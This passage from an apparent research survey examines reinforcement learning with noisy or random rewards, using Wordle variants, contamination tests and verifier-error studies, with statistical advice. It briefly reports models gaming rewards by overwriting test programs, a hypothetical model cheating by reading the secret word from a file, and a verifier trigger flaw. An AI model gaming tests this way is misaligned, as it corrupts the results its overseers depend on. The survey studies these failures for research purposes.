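An agent trained on Fibble could learn to read false clues if its rewards were correct, so the program must base the reward on the secret word and not on the displayed colours. If it rewarded five displayed greens, the right answer would never earn the reward, because one of its tiles always shows a false colour. A guess with four true greens would earn it 10% of the time, since the lie has a one-in-five chance of falling on the remaining tile and then a one-in-two chance of being green. The false negative rate would be 100%, so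 J would be negative and training would favour near misses over right answers.

The false clues would also make good play harder to recognise. Tajwar and colleagues compared 20 games for each secret word. If each game had different random false clues, some games would be lost through bad luck, and training would discourage the good guesses made in them. This effect would average out over many games, but learning would take longer.

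An agent might also learn a rule that works only for the number of lies it trained with. For example, the filter for one lie removes the secret word after the first row if that row has zero or two false tiles. Training with a varying number of lies would encourage the agent to weigh the evidence, much as the calculation for independent errors does.

Experiments that train agents on false clues in word-guessing games are hard to find. The closest is a number-guessing game in *Towards Trustworthy Multi-Turn LLM Agents via Behavioral Guidance*. The agent has 15 guesses to find a secret number between 0 and 10,000. After each guess, it receives a noisy hint about its distance from the number. The noise is 1000 × 0.2^t on turn t, or 200 on the first turn, 40 on the second and 8 on the third. The agent knows that the noise shrinks but not how fast. Finding the number on turn t earns a reward of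 100/t.

The agent uses GPT-4.1-mini with fixed parameters. After each batch of 20 games, the system derives rules from the successful ones for what to do in a given situation, then tests those rules in later games. Average reward rose over 30 batches and became steadier after about the fifteenth. The same model without this system did not improve consistently, even when its prompt included examples of successful games. So an agent can learn to handle unreliable clues by recording what worked.

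The unreliable hints in this game are much easier to handle than those in Fibble. They become almost exact after the fifth turn, and an exact distance leaves at most two possible numbers. An agent can do well by discounting the early hints and relying on the later ones. In Fibble, the last row is as unreliable as the first, so the agent has to combine the clues from every row. The experiment's Wordle games used only true clues.

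Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, tested models on 96 hidden systems that they could explore by asking questions. One is a coin puzzle in which the balance gives a false reading once in every ten weighings. The models received no training on these tasks. In a separate test with circuits and ciphers, Yin and colleagues gave three models the answers to their queries either immediately after each query or all together at the end. Accuracy was almost the same either way, even though immediate answers should help a model choose better queries. The answers in that test were all true. A model that doesn't adapt its questions to true answers would have even more trouble with false ones, because a good next question often has to test whether an earlier clue was right.

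## What small benchmarks show about robustness, and what they miss

The program that runs a game of Wordle stores the secret word, so it can always compute the true reward. Researchers also know the best possible average score, so they can measure how far any agent falls short of it. They can also make one tile per row false and change nothing else. Real tasks rarely offer any of these advantages. Nobody can calculate the best possible business plan, and a flawed judge of business plans will usually make several kinds of mistake at once.

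In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) used a similarly small task to study how a model learns to do something it rarely does. The model had to produce a particular 14-word film quotation and earned a reward only if it got every word right. Before reinforcement learning, they taught some copies of each model the quotation from examples. The table gives the share of outputs that contained the quotation before and after reinforcement learning.

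| Model | Untaught, before | Untaught, after | Taught, before | Taught, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

The untaught Qwen3-8B never wrote the quotation, so training had no rewarded output to reinforce. The taught copy learned to write it every time. In most real tasks, researchers can't set a behaviour's starting probability in this way and then measure what follows.

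Partial credit for similar text raised the untaught Qwen3-1.7B to nearly 50% instead of 10%. The same pattern appeared with one problem from AIME, a mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it 3.9% of the time before training, 10.2% after training with a right-or-wrong reward, and 92.2% after training with credit for intermediate steps. Clay and colleagues conclude that detailed rewards can teach a model new behaviour. Their results support the narrower claim that these rewards can make an existing behaviour more frequent, because a model that succeeds 3.9% of the time would almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 128 attempts. Copies that they had first trained to avoid the right answer still scored 0% after training with either reward.

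### Random rewards that raised a score

A benchmark can give misleading results even when its answer key is correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with rewards unrelated to its answers. J is zero for such rewards, so the theory of random errors predicts that accuracy will only drift. But Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for training on true rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains mostly disappeared on the newer AIME 2025.

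Shao and colleagues suspected clipping, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability, usually to within 20% of its earlier value. Once the probability leaves that range, clipping cancels updates that would move it further away but keeps those that would bring it back. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally within the range, so their only steady effect is to bring it back when it leaves.

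Clipping treats common and rare tokens differently. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit of 0.68 can take effect, and it pushes the probability up. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so clipping can push it back from either side. Over many updates, this difference could strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in computer code, and Shao and colleagues proposed that random rewards strengthened this habit.

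Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their training runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Runs without clipping often improved, and some runs with it got worse. They also calculated that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part that clipping changes. This is less convincing evidence than the runs, because it compares sizes and ignores direction. With random rewards, the ordinary part cancels out on average, so the much smaller part changed by clipping could still matter if it always favoured common tokens.

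Clipping made the model's outputs less varied during training, and without it they became more varied. Accuracy could rise in both cases, so a loss of variety doesn't explain the gains either.

### Questions the model had already seen

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had already seen the test questions. They gave each model the first part of a question and checked whether it could write the rest. One MATH-500 problem is to find how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Qwen2.5-7B saw only the first 40% of this problem, but it reproduced the rest word for word and gave the correct answer, 7.

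The table shows the share of questions that two models completed exactly from the first 60%.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Mathematical ability can't explain the difference between the model's scores on the two years of AIME, although each year has only 30 questions. The 2025 competition took place after the model's release.

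Wu and colleagues then trained the model on problems it could not have seen. They generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps, using 700 for training and 300 for testing. Since an exact match was nearly impossible, they gave partial credit. If the correct answer is b and the model gives a, the reward is

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|},\,1\right)$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 79.647 instead of 79.637 earns about 0.995. With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on 5-step problems and less on 10-step ones. Reversed rewards quickly ruined performance.

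The result fits the contamination explanation, but the new problems were also long decimal calculations, whereas MATH-500 consists of questions in words. A model that rarely gets such calculations right has few correct answers for random rewards to strengthen.

Part of the original gain may also come from a low starting score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had not been trained for conversation, and it did much worse when questions were in chat format. Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly brought it up to the score it already reached without that format.

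In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorised answers inside the model. They took 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had answered wrongly before training on spurious rewards and correctly afterwards. A detector flagged 79 of them as likely cases of recall. For those 79 questions, they halved the activity of 50 neurons linked to recall. Accuracy on all 128 questions fell from 100% to 85.2%, while accuracy on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench stayed the same.

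This suggests that some of the gain relied on stored answers, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. The detector flagged no questions in AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so the intervention never ran there and the scores could not change. The model's answers to the 128 questions were all correct at the start, so any disturbance could only lower the score. Yan and colleagues also treated a question as leaked if the model got it right only after training, which assumes part of what they wanted to show. They applied this rule to MinervaMath, another benchmark, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B had completed only one of its 272 questions exactly in Wu and colleagues' test.

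### Are stronger models more likely to gain?

Chen and colleagues think the effect depends on how often the model is already right. Suppose n of the 16 answers in a group are right. With true rewards, the right answers score a total of n(16 − n)/16 above the group average. With coin-flip rewards, that total is zero on average. Chen and colleagues call the difference damage. It is 4 when eight answers are right and 1.75 when 14 are right, so a model that is usually right loses less than one that is right half the time. For a strong model, more of the damage also comes from rejecting right answers than from rewarding wrong ones, and they expect this to make improvement more likely.

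This helps explain why random rewards might do a strong model little harm, but not why a model would improve, since the average push towards right answers is zero at every accuracy. The damage is also just as small when only two of the 16 answers are right.

Chen and colleagues' experiments are more informative. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on a stronger model's reasoning, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards. That run had no clipping and later collapsed, but the model also improved with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have seen the test questions, did not make similar gains, so contamination alone isn't enough to produce a large gain. The runs don't show that a model can improve without contamination, because both the Llama model's base and its teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500, as Chen and colleagues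 note.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested this more directly with newly generated arithmetic word problems and versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its original training. One version, from the start of mid-training (a late stage that uses more task-focused text), solved 13.5% of the problems at first. It gained an average of 26.8 points across eight runs with random rewards, and four of those runs finished between 59.0% and 77.5%. Memorised test questions cannot explain these gains, though the model may have learned from many similar problems.

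Chance could explain more of these results than the average suggests. If random rewards made accuracy drift without any tendency to rise, the expected result would stay at 13.5%. At most 23% of runs could then finish at 59% or higher, because those runs alone would bring the average up to 13.5%. With that limit, four or more of eight runs could finish that high up to about 9% of the time. This was also the largest average gain among the 12 mid-training versions that Mao and colleagues tested. Only three versions gained more than 10 points on average, and the worst lost 11.8.

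In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two versions of the model on the same answers with the same random rewards. Over 16 runs, the mid-training version gained 13.7 points on average, while the version from just before mid-training gained 2.9. The quality of the answers therefore cannot explain the difference.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with meaningless strings. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a math problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. They conclude that random rewards can bring out an ability that the model has but rarely uses. They acknowledge that training may only change the model's wording in a way that produces right answers more reliably.

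The choice of training questions also matters. When Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100 mathematics questions with random rewards, its mathematics scores rose. With 10,000 general chat prompts, it hardly improved on MATH and got worse on AMC, a set of competition problems. Training OLMo 3 on 100 mathematics questions lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 86% to about 32%, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from about 65% to 62%. With 10,000 mixed prompts, its scores collapsed on every benchmark they tracked. The small and large sets differed in subject and repetition as well as size, so the experiment cannot separate these effects.

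Clay and colleagues think that training on a narrow set of questions strengthens the model's existing habits, which helps if those habits are right. If so, a model that answers 86% of GSM8K questions correctly should have benefited, but it did not. That result also conflicts with the idea that stronger models gain more. The training questions may have been much harder than GSM8K, which would have given training more chances to strengthen wrong habits.

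No single explanation fits all these results. Some runs improved without clipping, others improved on new problems, and a fairly accurate model collapsed. The dispute matters for the experiments with flipped rewards because a high Qwen score after noisy training might have little to do with the correct part of the reward. This objection does not undermine Lv and colleagues' result with 40% of questions flipped. Gupta and Joshi report that learning stopped when they raised the share to 50%, so their model needed the remaining signal.

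### One model family and one subject

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Some also tested other model families, but few trained models had more than 32 billion parameters, and most tasks were mathematical. Contamination therefore casts doubt on every result that used Qwen2.5-Math with MATH-500 or AIME 2024, not only the random-reward experiments.

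Other models may be more or less robust, depending on the type of error. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a rate of flipped rewards that a Qwen model tolerated. Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment on cheating in which the order was reversed. Researchers first trained six models on examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating, then used a reward that the models could exploit by overwriting the test program. Two Qwen models began cheating within 100 steps. The other four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, cheated little or not at all. Ranking models by their tolerance of random errors may therefore be no help in predicting which ones will exploit a flaw.

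### Errors that a simple noise model leaves out

A program that flips each reward independently is easy to write, but real checkers often repeat their mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker's failures on eight answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53. By the formula Kohli used for panels of judges, averaging eight such errors reduces noise only as much as averaging 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent ones. Part of the correlation may reflect how hard each question was.

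Suppose a checker rejects 20% of right answers, and a model answers a question correctly eight times. If the errors are independent, the checker rejects all eight answers in about one group out of 400,000, but if it always treats the eight alike, it rejects them all in one group out of five. GRPO learns nothing from such a group. If the checker's error on that question is fixed, more training won't help.

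Natural errors can also depend on details that a small test never includes. One audit found a checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or higher. A benchmark with smaller numbers would miss this flaw. In the same audit, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of mathematically identical rewrites of the correct answer. A single error rate for "rule-based verifiers" is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report the configuration.

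A verifier's error rates can also change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without an answer key that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one, presumably because stronger models make more convincing mistakes. If the verifier's false negative rate were 10% in both cases, J would fall from 0.58 to 0.07. A designer who measured J only at the start would overestimate how fast the policy would learn later.

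A similar decline can happen within one training run. Some methods treat the model's most common answer to a question as correct, so they don't need an answer key. In one such run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the observed reward kept rising. For checkers that use an answer key, Gupta and Joshi regard this kind of decline as a hypothesis, since the main evidence comes from comparing different models outside training.

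A Wordle program avoids this problem because it compares each guess with the secret word, so even a skilled player can't make a wrong guess look more correct than it is.

### How much 30 games can show

An agent that wins 18 of 30 games has a win rate of 60%, but luck could have moved that figure a long way. A common method for estimating the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

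Here p̂ is the observed win rate, n is the number of games, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 42% to 75%. The interval for a second agent that won 22 games would overlap most of the first agent's, even though the second agent would look clearly better on a leaderboard.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true win rates of 60% and 70%, each agent must play about 350 games, which takes nearly a year at one puzzle a day. Giving both agents the same puzzles reduces this number, because a difficult word then counts against both. Wordle is also small enough to test an agent on all 2,315 original answers. If the agent always plays the same way, this removes sampling error for that list.

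Playing more games doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Mao and colleagues ran training eight times from the same starting model. Four runs finished at 59% accuracy or higher, and the reported average implies that the other four averaged between 8% and 17%, close to the starting accuracy of 13.5%. A team that trained only once could have reported either a large gain or none.

Reporting the best run also distorts results, because it shows what is possible rather than what a developer training one model can usually expect. When Mao and colleagues trained their mid-training version on answers from the earlier one, the best of 16 runs reached 80%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points.

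### Deciding what counts as a win

Even a test with a correct answer key and thousands of games can give several different scores. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. The time horizon is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time.

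Suppose a model plays 30 games of Wordle. It wins 18 honestly, wins six by reading the secret word from a file, and loses six. Its win rate is 80% if the researcher counts the six cheated games as wins, 60% if they count as losses, and 75% if they are left out. Leaving them out assumes that, without cheating, the model would have won those games as often as the others. If it cheats mainly when it is about to lose, 75% is too high.

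The choice can matter much more for a time horizon, because evaluators estimate it by fitting a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths. If a model cheats mostly on the longest tasks, how evaluators count those attempts can determine whether the curve falls below 50% within the tested range or far beyond it.

Gupta and Joshi report that the method used to extract a final answer from the model's text can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points. Many of the losses from noisy rewards are smaller than that.

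### What could carry over from a word game

Some conclusions from Wordle also apply to other problems, such as diagnosing an illness or finding a fault in an engine. A program that rules out every answer that conflicts with any clue will rule out the correct answer after one false clue. Keeping a probability for each answer avoids this. The counting bounds apply wherever someone can list the possible answers and put an upper limit on the number of false clues.

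Most of the numbers from a small benchmark do not carry over to other tasks. Independent clues become useless at an error rate of two thirds only because each tile has three colours. Win rates depend on the word list and the number of guesses, so a fall from 90% to 40% in one game does not predict how far performance will fall in another task.

Poor results also need careful interpretation. A language model that loses at Fibble may be unable to reason from conflicting evidence, or it may just have trouble tracking letters, because splitting text into tokens tends to obscure spelling. The first weakness would matter when the model reads contradictory documents, while the second probably wouldn't. Researchers could test this by giving the model the same logical problem with numbers or names instead of letters. Clay and colleagues did something similar when they followed their film quotation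 with a mathematics problem and saw the same pattern.

In many open-ended tasks, nobody can list all the possible answers. A manager who asks an agent why sales fell can't supply a list of 2,315 explanations that is certain to include the true one. The rate of false evidence is also unknown, since one department may have a reason to hide its own mistakes. The agent can still consider several explanations and look for independent evidence, but the Fibble filter doesn't give it an exact rule for doing so.

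The designer may also have described the goal badly. Gupta and Joshi cite a medical experiment in which a strong judge scored answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The judge's errors didn't grow during training, but judges that didn't use the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The rubric seems to have rewarded something other than good answers, and a more accurate judge would not have fixed that. This problem can hardly arise in Wordle, because everyone agrees what it means to find the word.

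Small tests are most convincing against general claims, because one counterexample is enough. Egashira and colleagues' "python" trigger, for example, refutes the idea that a low error rate always makes a verifier safe, but experiments on arithmetic can't show how often real verifiers contain such a flaw. Small tests also make it feasible to look for causes. Those researchers trained about 60 models with different trigger phrases, which would be impractical with a frontier model. If a defence fails in such a simple setting, its developers learn something useful with little compute, and if it works, they know which conditions to change next.

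### Making results comparable

Every training study could report a trusted reward beside the one used for training. The gap between them shows both exploitation and harmless inflation, such as that from Zhang's leaky program tests. Scoring a random sample of answers with the trusted checker at regular intervals is enough to show a large gap, and it also lets researchers measure false positives and false negatives on the current policy's answers. Gupta and Joshi recommend doing this at the start and end of training, and reporting the final model as well as the best one.

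Testing models from at least two families would show whether a result depends on Qwen's training data. Each setting also needs several runs, with every result reported. Three runs can show that outcomes vary widely, but they are too few to estimate how often training collapses. Even if all three succeed, the true failure rate could be above 50%.

A random-reward baseline shows how much a model improves when the reward contains no information about correctness. With rewards flipped in 40% of groups, Plesner and colleagues' Qwen3 8B kept about 80% of its normal improvement, measured from its score before training. But it also improved with 50% flipped, when only the format penalty carried information. Measured from the score it reached with 50% flipped, it kept 72% of the improvement that depended on correct rewards. A reward for format alone would be an even cleaner baseline.

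Finally, the test questions should be newer than the model, or generated for the experiment. Wu and colleagues' completion test is an easy way to check older benchmarks, although a model that can't complete a question may still have memorized its answer. Generated arithmetic problems avoid this problem but test a narrow skill, so they work best alongside recent questions written by people. Those questions also need to be replaced over time. The May 2025 version of LiveMathBench was new to Qwen2.5, but it may be in the training data of a model trained in 2026.
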